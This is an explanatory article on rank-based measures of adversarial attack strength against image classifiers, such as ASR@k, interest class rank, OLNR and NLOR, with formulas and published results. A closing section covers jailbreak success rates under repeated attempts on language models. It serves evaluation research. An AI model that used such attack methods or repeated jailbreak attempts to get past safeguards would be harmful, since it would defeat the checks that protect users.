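# Measuring the strength of adversarial attacks by class rank: ASR@k and related metrics

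## Image classifiers, adversarial attacks and the usual success rate

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small change to an image meant to make the classifier predict the wrong class. Researchers usually grade attacks by success rate, the share of attacked images for which the classifier's top-ranked class is wrong. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups argued that this measure is too coarse, because a classifier ranks all its classes and an attack can push the correct one down by one place or by hundreds. They proposed measures of how far the correct class falls.

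### From an image to a ranked list

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one score, a logit, for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the list of logits that a network computes from an image x. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₘ of the m classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

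The probabilities sum to 1, and the classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so sorting by logit or by probability gives the same list. A class's rank is its position in that list, with 1 the highest. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with three classes, whose logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, so the classes rank first, second and third.

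With only three classes, the correct class can fall at most two places in the ranking. Most work on rank uses ImageNet, a photo collection whose classification contest has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so the organisers gave each image one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which one to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. This measure is called top-5 accuracy, while top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-ranked class. They also tried a score that penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores put the contestants in the same order, and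 from 2012 the contest used only top-5 accuracy.

The two scores still in use, top-1 and top-5 accuracy, both have known faults. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes the official label as often one of many equally valid descriptions of a picture. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of models' top-1 errors to missing labels. One example is a photo labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. Top-5 accuracy allows for such cases, but *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) warns that it may also hide real mistakes about single objects. Under the top-1 rule, an attack that changes the answer for the ox photo to "barn" counts as a full success, even though the photo shows a barn.

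### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and the classifier receives x + δ. The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could change the classifier's output by replacing the whole picture. This limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and it depends on how size is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these matches human perception perfectly. Zhang and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Some papers would write the same budget as 16.

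In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size a, then moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score adds ε·a·n to it. No input changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. Inception v3, a network that many of these experiments attack, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 inputs. On another ImageNet network, GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

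An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, which means the true class no longer ranks first. A targeted attack succeeds only if a class t, which the attacker chose in advance, ranks first. The choice of t matters a good deal, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access to the target model, so they compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and apply it to the target, where it often works too. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia et al., 2023) reviews dozens of methods for making transfer attacks succeed more often.

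### The attacks that recur

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes the loss J that the network's training minimised, usually cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability), and makes one step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here y is the true class. FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured a top-1 error of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet under FGSM, for ε between 2 and 32 on the 255 scale.

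I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method, repeats the step with a smaller size α. After each step it clips the image back inside the budget:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₜ, y)))

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and tied the number of steps to the budget, which gives 20 steps at a budget of 16 but only two or three at a budget of 2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is almost the same procedure as I-FGSM. According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference is that I-FGSM starts at the clean image and PGD starts at a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run PGD again from a new point if it fails.

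Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test of robustness. On small-image datasets, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. But loss doesn't determine the true class's rank. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which can drop to one in a million while the class still ranks second, if a single wrong class has nearly all the rest.

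The least-likely-class variants target the class that the network ranks last on the clean image and take one or more gradient steps to reduce the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative version caused misclassification in more than 99% of cases. These attacks are targeted, but researchers often score them as untargeted, counting any misclassification as a success.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer at all. At each step it approximates the network by a linear function around the current image. For every rival class it then estimates the distance to the boundary where that class would draw level with the current answer:

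distance to class k = |gap between the two scores| / ‖difference between their gradients‖

DeepFool moves the image to the nearest estimated class boundary, checks the classifier's answer, and repeats until the answer changes. In experiments, a 2% overshoot carried the image across the boundary, and the average perturbation was about a fifth the size of FGSM's. The procedure does not reward moving the image any further once it has crossed.

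The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack also keeps the perturbation small, but does so by minimising a sum:

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

A binary search finds a suitable weight c. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed all others. Carlini and Wagner normally set it to zero, so a tie was enough. "CW" also names a loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which Zhang and colleagues maximise with I-FGSM under a fixed budget. A result for "CW" may therefore come from either procedure, and the two may leave the true class at different ranks.

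### ASR@1 and the two ways to count it

The usual attack success rate, ASR@1, is for an untargeted attack on N images:

ASR@1 = (number of images i with C(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / N

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes C(xᵢ + δᵢ) = tᵢ. Some papers call the success rate the "fooling rate", but the two terms don't always mean exactly the same thing, because yᵢ can be either the ground-truth label or the model's prediction before the attack. *FDA* (2019), which introduced an attack on a network's internal features, defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images whose predicted label changed. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) gives the same definition as a formula. Under this definition, an attack succeeds even if it changes one wrong answer into another or accidentally corrects a mistake.

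Papers also differ on whether to include images that the model misclassified before the attack. If these images are included and success means that the prediction differs from the true label, an attack that does nothing has a success rate equal to the model's error rate on clean images. For the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 78.4%, that rate is 21.6%.

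Suppose a model classifies 780 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes 700 of those wrong. On the other 220, the attack changes the answer 150 times, ten of them to the correct class. Its success rate over all images is 91.0% when measured against the ground truth and 85.0% when measured against the model's clean predictions. Over the correctly classified images alone, it is 89.7%. The six-point gap between the first two rates is bigger than many of the improvements reported in papers on new attacks, so success rates are hard to compare unless their conventions are stated. Mopuri and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on 10,000 images that the models classified correctly, where the label and the clean prediction are the same. Zhang and colleagues use a set of 1,000 images that includes some misclassified ones.

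For transfer experiments, Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial images that fool the surrogate and Q is how many of those also fool the target model. The glossary of the same survey defines it more simply as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies. If an attack fools the surrogate on half the images, and half of those also fool the target, the rate is 50% by the first definition and could be as low as 25% by the second. The two definitions give nearly the same rate for attacks that almost always fool the surrogate.

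The choice of reference label can also affect the attack itself. Kurakin and colleagues found that a model trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, because the perturbation was computed from the true label and carried information about that label. They recommended computing attacks from the model's own prediction instead.

### Equal scores, unequal damage

All these conventions depend only on which class ranks first. For the photo of the ox, a network might rank "ox" first and "barn" second. One attack swaps the two, leaving "ox" second of 1,000 classes, while another moves "ox" to last place. If each attack has the same effect on the correct class of every test image, both have an ASR@1 of 100%.

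Real attacks range from nearly the smallest possible drop in rank to nearly the largest. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool almost always swapped the top two classes and never pushed the originally predicted class below third. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that succeeded on every image and moved the true class to an average rank of 1,000 out of 1,000.

Class rank may not matter to someone who reads only the top answer. Mopuri and colleagues concede that a robust system should resist every change of label equally, but they argue that some mistakes are more serious than others. Mixing up two dog breeds may be tolerable, while misreading a stop sign is not. Rank is only a rough measure of that seriousness, since the second-ranked class can be a poor substitute for the true one. It is a better guide to whether the correct answer is still near the top of the list, which matters in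 a system that offers its user five suggestions.

Zhang and colleagues credit Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio with first noting the limitation, in a 2016 paper. Its companion paper from the same year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, already contained data that showed the problem, because it reported both top-1 and top-5 accuracy under attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It tested training on adversarial images as a defence, but included an undefended Inception v3 for comparison. The undefended model's accuracy was as follows, with budgets on the 255 scale:

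| Attack | Top-1, budget 2 | Top-5, budget 2 | Top-1, budget 16 | Top-5, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely | 30.8% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 57.2% |
| I-FGSM | 31.4% | 43.1% | 25.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative least-likely | 23.3% | 49.3% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Without any attack, the network's top-1 accuracy was about 78% and its top-5 accuracy about 94%. At a budget of 16, the one-step least-likely attack and I-FGSM differed by less than four points in top-1 accuracy but by 28 points in top-5 accuracy. The true class ranked second to fifth on 27.7% of all images after the one-step attack, compared with 2.9% after I-FGSM.

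At a budget of 2, top-1 and top-5 accuracy rank two attacks in opposite orders. The iterative least-likely attack beats I-FGSM by eight points on top-1, but I-FGSM leads by six on top-5 because it more often pushes the true class out of the first five places. By contrast, the ImageNet organisers had found that top-1 and top-5 gave the same ranking for contestants on ordinary photographs.

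## The rank-based measures and how to compute them

To compute a rank-based measure, a researcher records the classifier's logits for each image twice, once before the attack and once after it. In either list, the rank of a class c is

rank(c) = 1 + (number of classes whose logit is higher than that of c)

The list for the clean image gives each class's old rank, and the list for the attacked image gives its new rank. Under this formula, classes with equal logits share the better rank. Exact ties are rare, but a tie satisfies the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective when κ is zero, so evaluation code needs a fixed rule for ties.

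Most of the measures track a single class from the old list to the new one, but cosine similarity and NRT distance compare the entire lists.

### ASR@k

A stricter rule than ASR@1 is that the correct class must leave the top five, or the top hundred. *FDA* plotted success rates of this kind in 2019 and credited the measure to a 2018 paper by Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu. In 2020, Mopuri and colleagues called it FR@K, the fooling rate at rank K, and gave this formula:

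FR@K = (number of images whose pre-attack label is outside the top K after the attack) / N

The pre-attack label is the class that the network predicted for the clean image. At K = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues computed it for seven values of K between 1 and 100. They note that K can be at most 999 when there are 1,000 classes, since no class can rank lower than 1,000th. After a success, at least K other labels have higher confidence than the pre-attack label, though they mistakenly give the minimum as K − 1. For example, a class that has left the top five has at least five others above it.

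Zhang and colleagues use the name ASR@k, follow the ground-truth class instead of the predicted one, and extend the measure to targeted attacks. With yᵢ for the true class of image i and tᵢ for the attacker's target, the definitions are:

Untargeted: ASR@k = (number of images where the new rank of yᵢ > k) / N

Targeted: ASR@k = (number of images where the new rank of tᵢ ≤ k) / N

Their wording differs from these formulas at the boundary. They write that an untargeted attack succeeds if the true class's rank is "larger than or equal to k". Every rank is at least 1, so at k = 1 that rule would count every image as a success, even if the attack changed nothing. For targeted attacks, they require the target class's rank to be "smaller than the given k", which is impossible at k = 1. Both rules contradict their statement that ASR@1 is the conventional success rate.

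Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues use the strict inequality in a worked example, where a true class at rank 20 is a success at k = 10, because 10 < 20, and a failure at k = 30. But they seem to return to the looser wording when they report that their strongest attack reaches 100% ASR@k even when k equals the number of classes. Under the strict rule, ASR@1000 on ImageNet is zero for every attack, and the hardest achievable threshold is 999. Code that tests for rank ≥ k reports ASR@4 as ASR@5. The error hardly matters at k = 500, but it can be large at small k because many attacks leave the true class just below first place.

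A larger k makes it harder for an untargeted attack to succeed and easier for a targeted one. Recent papers on targeted attacks often report two values of k. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives average success rates on ImageNet of 67.14% for top-1 and 95.43% for top-5. It includes the top-5 rate on the grounds that ImageNet has too many similar classes for top-1 to be a good guide. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) also reports targeted top-1 and top-5 rates. Because the top-5 criterion is easier to meet, these top-5 rates are not comparable with another paper's top-1 rates.

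The untargeted version is now also used for models that match images with captions. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top k after the attack. ASR@1 remains common, though. For example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, scores them by the ordinary success rate against the ground-truth label.

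ASR@k is based on the rank of one class per image. Some attacks try to put several chosen classes at the top of the ranking in a set order, so they need a different success rule.

### Interest class rank

Anyone who reports ASR@k must choose k. Zhang and colleagues introduced the interest class rank (ICR) to avoid that choice. It is simply the new rank of the class that matters to the attack:

ICRᵢ = new rank of yᵢ (untargeted), or new rank of tᵢ (targeted)

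A strong untargeted attack has a high ICR (at best 1,000 on ImageNet), and a strong targeted attack has a low one (at best 1). For a single image, the ICR determines success or failure at every k, so it contains the same information as the full series of ASR@k results. Gu and colleagues list it next to the fooling rate in their survey, as a more detailed measure of transfer.

Computing the ICR requires the complete list of logits or probabilities. If an online service returns only its top five labels, a researcher can compute ASR@1 to ASR@5, but not the ICR of an image whose true class is missing from the five.

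### Old and new labels

An attack replaces one predicted class with another, and *FDA* proposed a measure for each of the two:

OLNR = new rank of the class that the network predicted before the attack

NLOR = old rank of the class that the network predicts after the attack

Both measures are useful because a successful attack can be weak in two ways. It may change the answer to a very similar class, which usually means a low NLOR. Or it may change the answer to a remote class but leave the original class with a fairly high probability, which means a low OLNR. *FDA* found that existing attacks tended to do well on one measure and badly on the other.

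NLOR depends on how low the network ranked the new label before the attack, which is only loosely related to how different the old and new classes are. Mopuri and colleagues proposed separate measures for differences in meaning and appearance.

OLNR and untargeted ICR are identical when the network classified the clean image correctly. Otherwise, OLNR tracks the rank of the class the network first predicted, while ICR tracks the rank of the true class. If the network mistakes a photo of a wolf for a husky and the attack then lowers the score for "wolf", the ICR rises but the OLNR may not. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the mean ICR was 1,000 and the mean OLNR was 979.63. They attribute the gap to images the network had misclassified before the attack.

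The averages also differ. *FDA* computes mean OLNR and NLOR only over the images that the network misclassifies after the attack, which can make a stronger attack look weaker. Suppose attack P fools a network on 50 of 100 images and sends the original class to rank 500 each time. Attack Q does the same on those 50 images and also fools the network on the other 50, where it sends the original class to rank 2. Q is at least as strong as P on every image, but its mean OLNR is 251, while P's is 500.

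An average over all 100 images avoids the problem. When the attack fails, the old label stays at rank 1, so the conversion is

mean new rank over all images = 1 + F × (mean OLNR − 1)

where F is the share of images whose label changed, and the mean OLNR covers only those images. The result is 250.5 for P and 251 for Q, which puts them in the right order. A reader can apply this formula to any paper that reports both the fooling rate and OLNR.

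### Comparing whole lists of logits

Cosine similarity treats the old logits z and the new logits z′ as two arrows in a space with one dimension per class, and measures the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (z₁z′₁ + … + z_C z′_C) / (‖z‖ × ‖z′‖)

C is the number of classes and ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions, so lower values indicate a larger change. Some papers instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and is higher for larger changes.

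*FDA* describes NRT distance in words, as the average shift in the rank of the kth ordered statistic, taken over every k. The simplest formula that fits this description is the mean rank shift:

mean rank shift = (|new rank − old rank|, summed over all C entries) / C

"Normalised" in the name suggests some further scaling, but the paper gives no formula for it. *FDA* recommends the measure because it is robust to outliers. One very large logit can dominate the cosine, but no entry in a ranking can move more than C − 1 places.

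### A five-class example

A made-up example shows how the measures can disagree. A network has five classes, A to E, and its logits for a clean image are (5, 3, 0, −3, −5). The true class is A, so the network is right, and the old ranks run from 1 for A to 5 for E. Three attacks change the logits as follows:

| | New logits, A to E | Success at k = 1 | Success at k = 2 | ICR and OLNR | NLOR | Cosine similarity | Mean rank shift |
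|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 3, 5, 0, −3, −5 | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Attack 2 | −5, 5, 3, 0, −3 | yes | yes | 5 | 2 | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Attack 3 | 3, 0, −3, −5, 5 | yes | no | 2 | 5 | 0.07 | 1.6 |

Attack 1 swaps A and B and leaves the other classes in place. Attack 2 moves A from first place to last, so each of the other classes moves up by one. Attack 3 moves E from last place to first, so each of the others moves down by one.

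All three attacks succeed at k = 1. Every row contains the same five logits, so softmax always assigns 87.5% to the wrong class with the logit of 5. The true class has a probability of 11.8% after attacks 1 and 3, but only 0.004% after attack 2, which is the only attack that also succeeds at k = 2.

Cosine similarity and mean rank shift distinguish attack 1 from the other two attacks but have the same values for attacks 2 and 3. Attacks 2 and 3 each move one class by four places and four classes by one place, so the mean rank shift is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6 for both. In both cases, the products of the old and new logits add up to 5 and each list of logits has a squared length of 68, so the cosine similarity is 5/68, or about 0.07.

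These values match because the reordering in attack 3 is the reverse of the one in attack 2. Reversing a reordering never changes the mean rank shift, and it doesn't change the cosine if the attack only shuffles the same logit values among the classes. But it swaps OLNR and NLOR, which are 5 and 2 for attack 2, and 2 and 5 for attack 3.

Measures of the whole list therefore don't show which class moved. With a cosine of 0.07 and a mean rank shift of 1.6, the true class could have finished second or last. These measures describe how much of the output an attack disturbs, but a claim about the true class requires ICR, OLNR or ASR@k.

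Two transfer measures in the survey by Gu and colleagues, both proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2021, have the same limitation. The first measures how much a perturbation computed on a surrogate changes the target model's output, as a fraction of the change from a perturbation computed on the target itself. The second compares the directions in which the two models' outputs move.

### Layers and scales

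Published values of cosine similarity and NRT distance are hard to compare because papers can compute them on different layers. *FDA* uses the layer just before the logits. The entries in that layer are image features that don't correspond one-to-one with classes, so a change in rank means that some features have become stronger or weaker relative to others. On ResNet-152 and Inception v3, *FDA* reports cosine distances from 0.37 to 0.81 and NRT distances from 13.56 to 19.17.

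Zhang and colleagues report cosine similarities from 0.40 down to −0.21 and NRT distances from 257 to 360 for ResNet-50, but don't state which layer they used. The cosines must come from the logits, because some are negative. The layer before the logits in ResNet-50 holds averages of activations that are never negative, and two vectors with no negative entries can't have a cosine below zero.

The NRT values of Zhang and colleagues also fit a plain mean rank shift over 1,000 logits, for which a random reordering would give about 333, but those in *FDA* do not. *FDA* measures a layer with 2,048 entries in both networks, and a random reordering would shift them by about 683 places on average. A mean shift of only 19 places would leave the order almost intact, which is hard to reconcile with a cosine distance of 0.81. *FDA* may have expressed the shift as a percentage of the list's length. On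 that scale a random order gives 33, and values of 13 to 19 would be plausible. This is a guess from the numbers, so it is safest not to compare NRT values between the two papers.

Another weakness of cosine similarity on logits is that it changes when the same constant is added to every logit, even though the probabilities and ranks stay the same. Adding 10 to all the network's logits in the five-class example would raise the similarity for attack 2 from 0.07 to 0.89.

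In practice, the logits of many trained networks add up to almost zero, which limits the problem. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that the logits added up to 0.01 on average, while their absolute values added up to about 1,830. They found similar results for other networks and for attacked images. Subtracting the mean from each list of logits before computing the cosine removes the dependence on the constant entirely.

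### From ASR@k to mean rank

Papers usually report the ICR as an average over all test images. A short calculation from the definitions shows how that average relates to ASR@k. Suppose an untargeted attack leaves the true class of one image at rank R. The image then counts as a success at k = 1, 2, and so on up to R − 1, and as a failure at every larger k. It succeeds at R − 1 thresholds in all, so R equals 1 plus the number of successes. Averaging over the images gives

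mean ICR = 1 + ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@(C − 1)

with each ASR@k written as a fraction between 0 and 1. As a check, treat the three attacks in the five-class example as attacks on three different images. Their ICRs are 2, 5 and 2, with a mean of 3. ASR@1 is 1, and ASR@2, ASR@3 and ASR@4 are each 1/3, so the formula gives 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3.

For a targeted attack, an image whose target class ends at rank R succeeds at every k from R to C − 1, which is C − R thresholds. The formula becomes

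mean ICR = C − (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@(C − 1))

In the untargeted formula, the mean ICR gives equal weight to every threshold, and ImageNet has 999 of them. The first five matter most to someone reading a short list of suggestions, but they can add at most 5 to the mean, while the thresholds above 500 can add 499. An attack could therefore raise its mean ICR by 100 by pushing classes from rank 600 to rank 700, with no effect on the top of the list.

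Mopuri and colleagues summarise the FR@K curve by the area under it up to K = 100. This cutoff gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but an attack that moves the original class to rank 101 scores the same as one that moves it to rank 1,000. The area also depends on how the values of K are spaced along the axis, which the paper does not specify.

If an attack always leaves the original class in second place, its area as a fraction of the largest possible area depends on how the seven tested values of K are spaced on the axis. With straight lines joining the points, the fraction is about 0.005 when the axis shows K at its true scale and about 0.08 when the points are equally spaced. Mopuri and colleagues report 0.02 for DeepFool, which almost always leaves the original class second. Their areas can rank the attacks within the paper, but another researcher could not reproduce them without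 knowing the spacing.

### What a mean rank can hide

Zhang and colleagues write that the ICR indicates attack strength over the full range of k with a single value, which is true for one image but not for an average over images. For example, in two invented results on 1,000 classes, the first attack puts the true class at rank 100 for every image, while the second leaves it at rank 1 for 90% of images and moves it to rank 991 for the other 10%. Both have a mean ICR of 100, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 991 = 100, but ASR@1 is 100% for the first attack and 10% for the second.

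The order of the two attacks reverses at k = 100. The first has an ASR@k of 100% up to k = 99 and zero from there on, while the second stays at 10% until k = 990. An attacker who wants any wrong answer would choose the first attack. The second is better for pushing the true class near the bottom of the list on at least some images.

This example is close to the most extreme one possible. With a mean ICR of 100 on 1,000 classes, ASR@1 is at least 9.9%, which happens when the attack sends some true classes to rank 1,000 and leaves all others at rank 1. ASR@500 can be anything from zero to 19.8%. The mean ICR alone therefore constrains the success rates only loosely. The median helps a little, since it is 100 for the first attack and 1 for the second. A plot of ASR@k against k shows the full distribution of ranks, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting ASR@k for a wide range of k.

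### Baselines and rescaling

It is hard to judge whether a mean rank of 300 is high without something to compare it with. One natural baseline is a random order, in which every class is equally likely to land at every rank. The values below follow from that assumption and are not measurements of any network:

| Measure | Formula for C classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ICR | (C + 1) / 2 | 500.5 |
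| Mean rank shift | (C² − 1) / (3C) | about 333 |
| Untargeted ASR@1 | (C − 1) / C | 99.9% |
| Untargeted ASR@5 | (C − 5) / C | 99.5% |
| Targeted ASR@1 | 1 / C | 0.1% |

An untargeted attack that put the classes in random order would nearly maximise both ASR@1 and ASR@5, so neither measure can distinguish scrambling the ranking from driving the true class to the bottom. The mean ICR can distinguish them. With 1,000 classes, it is about 500 for a scrambled ranking and gets much closer to 1,000 only when the attack systematically pushes the true class down. The maximum mean rank shift for the same number of classes is 500, which a complete reversal of the order produces.

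With five classes, the baseline for mean rank shift is (25 − 1) / 15 = 1.6, which is also the value for attacks 2 and 3 in the earlier example. By this measure alone, each attack would look like a random shuffle, even though it moved one class from one end of the list to the other and kept the remaining four in order.

Ranks from datasets with different numbers of classes need rescaling. A simple choice is

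rescaled rank = (rank − 1) / (C − 1)

The rescaled rank is 0 for first place, 1 for last place and 0.5 on average for a random order. In an untargeted attack, its average equals the average of ASR@k over all k from 1 to C − 1, by the formula for mean ICR, so it can be read directly as a success rate.

Rescaling can reverse a comparison between datasets. In one transfer test by Zhang and colleagues, the true class ended at a mean rank of 8.23 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 48.32 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The attack looks stronger on CIFAR-100 by raw rank, but the rescaled values are 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. The attack pushed the true class well into the bottom half of the ranking on CIFAR-10 but left it near the random baseline on CIFAR-100.

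The rescaled rank is less suitable when the absolute rank matters. If a system shows five suggestions, a class in sixth place is left out whether there are ten classes or 1,000, but its rescaled rank is 0.56 with ten classes and 0.005 with 1,000. ASR@5 is the better measure for such a system.

### The other meaning of ASR@k

In research on language models, the k in ASR@k often refers to the number of attempts, not to class rank. Attacks are usually jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so attackers can keep trying. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR@N as the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is then the success rate for a single attempt.

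This rate rises with more attempts even if the attack stays the same. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts.

Other papers on language models use similar names for yet other quantities. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, so the success rate falls as k grows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a "Top-1" success rate in which the attacker samples many responses, a scoring model picks the best one, and a judge decides whether it counts as a success. They argue that this rate isn't comparable with the success rate of a single attempt.

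| Where ASR@k appears | What k counts | As k grows, the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, untargeted | places in the class ranking | falls or stays level |
| Image classifiers, targeted | places in the class ranking | rises or stays level |
| Language models, any attempt succeeds | attempts | rises or stays level |
| Language models, all attempts succeed | attempts | falls or stays level |

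Both meanings can also apply to a single image experiment. An attacker may run PGD from ten random starting points on each picture. The share of pictures on which at least one run changes the predicted class is a success rate within ten attempts, while the share whose true class leaves the top ten after one run is ASR@10 in the sense of Zhang and colleagues. A paper that reports "ASR@10" for such an attack has to state which of the two rates it reports.

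## White-box experiments: equal success rates, unequal ranks

Three studies from 2019 to 2022 measured how far white-box attacks on ImageNet-trained convolutional networks push the correct class down the ranking. In each study, some attacks with nearly the same success rate left the correct class at very different ranks. It is less clear whether pushing the class further down makes an attack stronger, because some attacks are designed to stop once the model's answer changes, and a correct class that always comes last is easy to identify from the ranking.

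### One procedure, several losses

The clearest comparisons keep the procedure and the budget fixed and change only the loss. *FDA* reports one from 2019, on 5,000 photos from a competition set that matches ImageNet's classes. Every attack took five gradient steps and could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. Three of the attacks were versions of PGD. One used the cross-entropy (CE) loss to lower the probability of the class that the network had predicted. Another used the CW loss, and a third raised the probability of the class that the network considered least likely. The results on ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, were:

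| Attack | Fooling rate | OLNR | NLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with CE | 99.50% | 247 | 21 |
| PGD with CW | 99.60% | 22 | 5 |
| PGD, least likely class | 88.15% | 90 | 594 |
| FDA | 97.69% | 380 | 413 |

The fooling rates of the CE and CW versions differ by only 0.1 points, but the old label's average new rank (OLNR) is 247 under CE and 22 under CW. On four other networks, the two fooling rates are also within half a point, while OLNR is roughly five to eleven times as high under CE as under CW.

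The least-likely version shows the opposite pattern. Its new labels had an average rank of 594 before the attack (the NLOR), but it left the old label at rank 90. The NLOR would have been 1,000 if the attack had always reached its target, so it must often have ended at another class.

The last row is the feature disruptive attack (FDA), which ignores the output layer. Inside a network, each layer produces activations, numbers that respond to features such as edges, textures or parts of objects. FDA compares each activation for the clean image with the average at the same location in the picture. It treats the activations above the average as support for the current prediction, and then maximises this quantity, summed over the layers:

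log ‖activations that were below average‖ − log ‖activations that were above average‖

FDA strengthens features that were weak in the clean image and weakens those that were strong. The idea came from an experiment that reconstructed images from a network's activations. After a PGD attack, the reconstruction still looked much like the one from the clean image, even though the network misclassified the attacked image. After FDA, the reconstruction no longer showed the original content. Of the four attacks, only FDA had both a high OLNR and a high NLOR.

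In 2022, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ResNet-50, with 1,000 images, 20 steps and a larger budget of 16/255. They added their own loss, relative cross-entropy (RCE), which lowers the true class's logit and raises all the others equally.

| Attack | ASR@1 | ICR | NLOR | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 100% | 753 | 160 | 0.25 |
| CW | 100% | 391 | 21 | 0.40 |
| Least likely class | 99.2% | 491 | 889 | 0.08 |
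| FDA | 100% | 620 | 517 | 0.06 |
| RCE | 100% | 1,000 | 571 | −0.21 |

These attacks have nearly the same ASR@1, but their mean ICRs range from 391 to the maximum of 1,000. On average, CW leaves the true class ranked higher than a random order would. RCE's mean is 1,000.00 to two decimal places, so it must rank the true class last on at least 995 of the 1,000 images.

Cosine similarity gives a different order. CE has the second-highest ICR, but FDA and the least-likely attack both change the direction of the logits more. NRT distance agrees with cosine similarity. CE looks weaker on these two measures because it pushes the true class far down the ranking but disturbs the order of the other classes less.

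Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with a quarter of the budget. The ICR fell from 753 to 629 for CE and from 391 to 277 for CW, but stayed at 1,000 for RCE. ASR@1 remained at 100% for both CE and CW. ASR@1 was already at its maximum with the smaller budget, so it could not measure any further damage from a larger perturbation. The same was true of the ICR for RCE.

### How stable the ranks are

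CE beats CW on rank in both studies, but the size of the gap varies widely. At a budget of 4/255, *FDA* reports an OLNR of 247 for CE and 22 for CW, while Zhang and colleagues report 604 and 259. The studies used different networks and different numbers of steps, five in *FDA* and 20 in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

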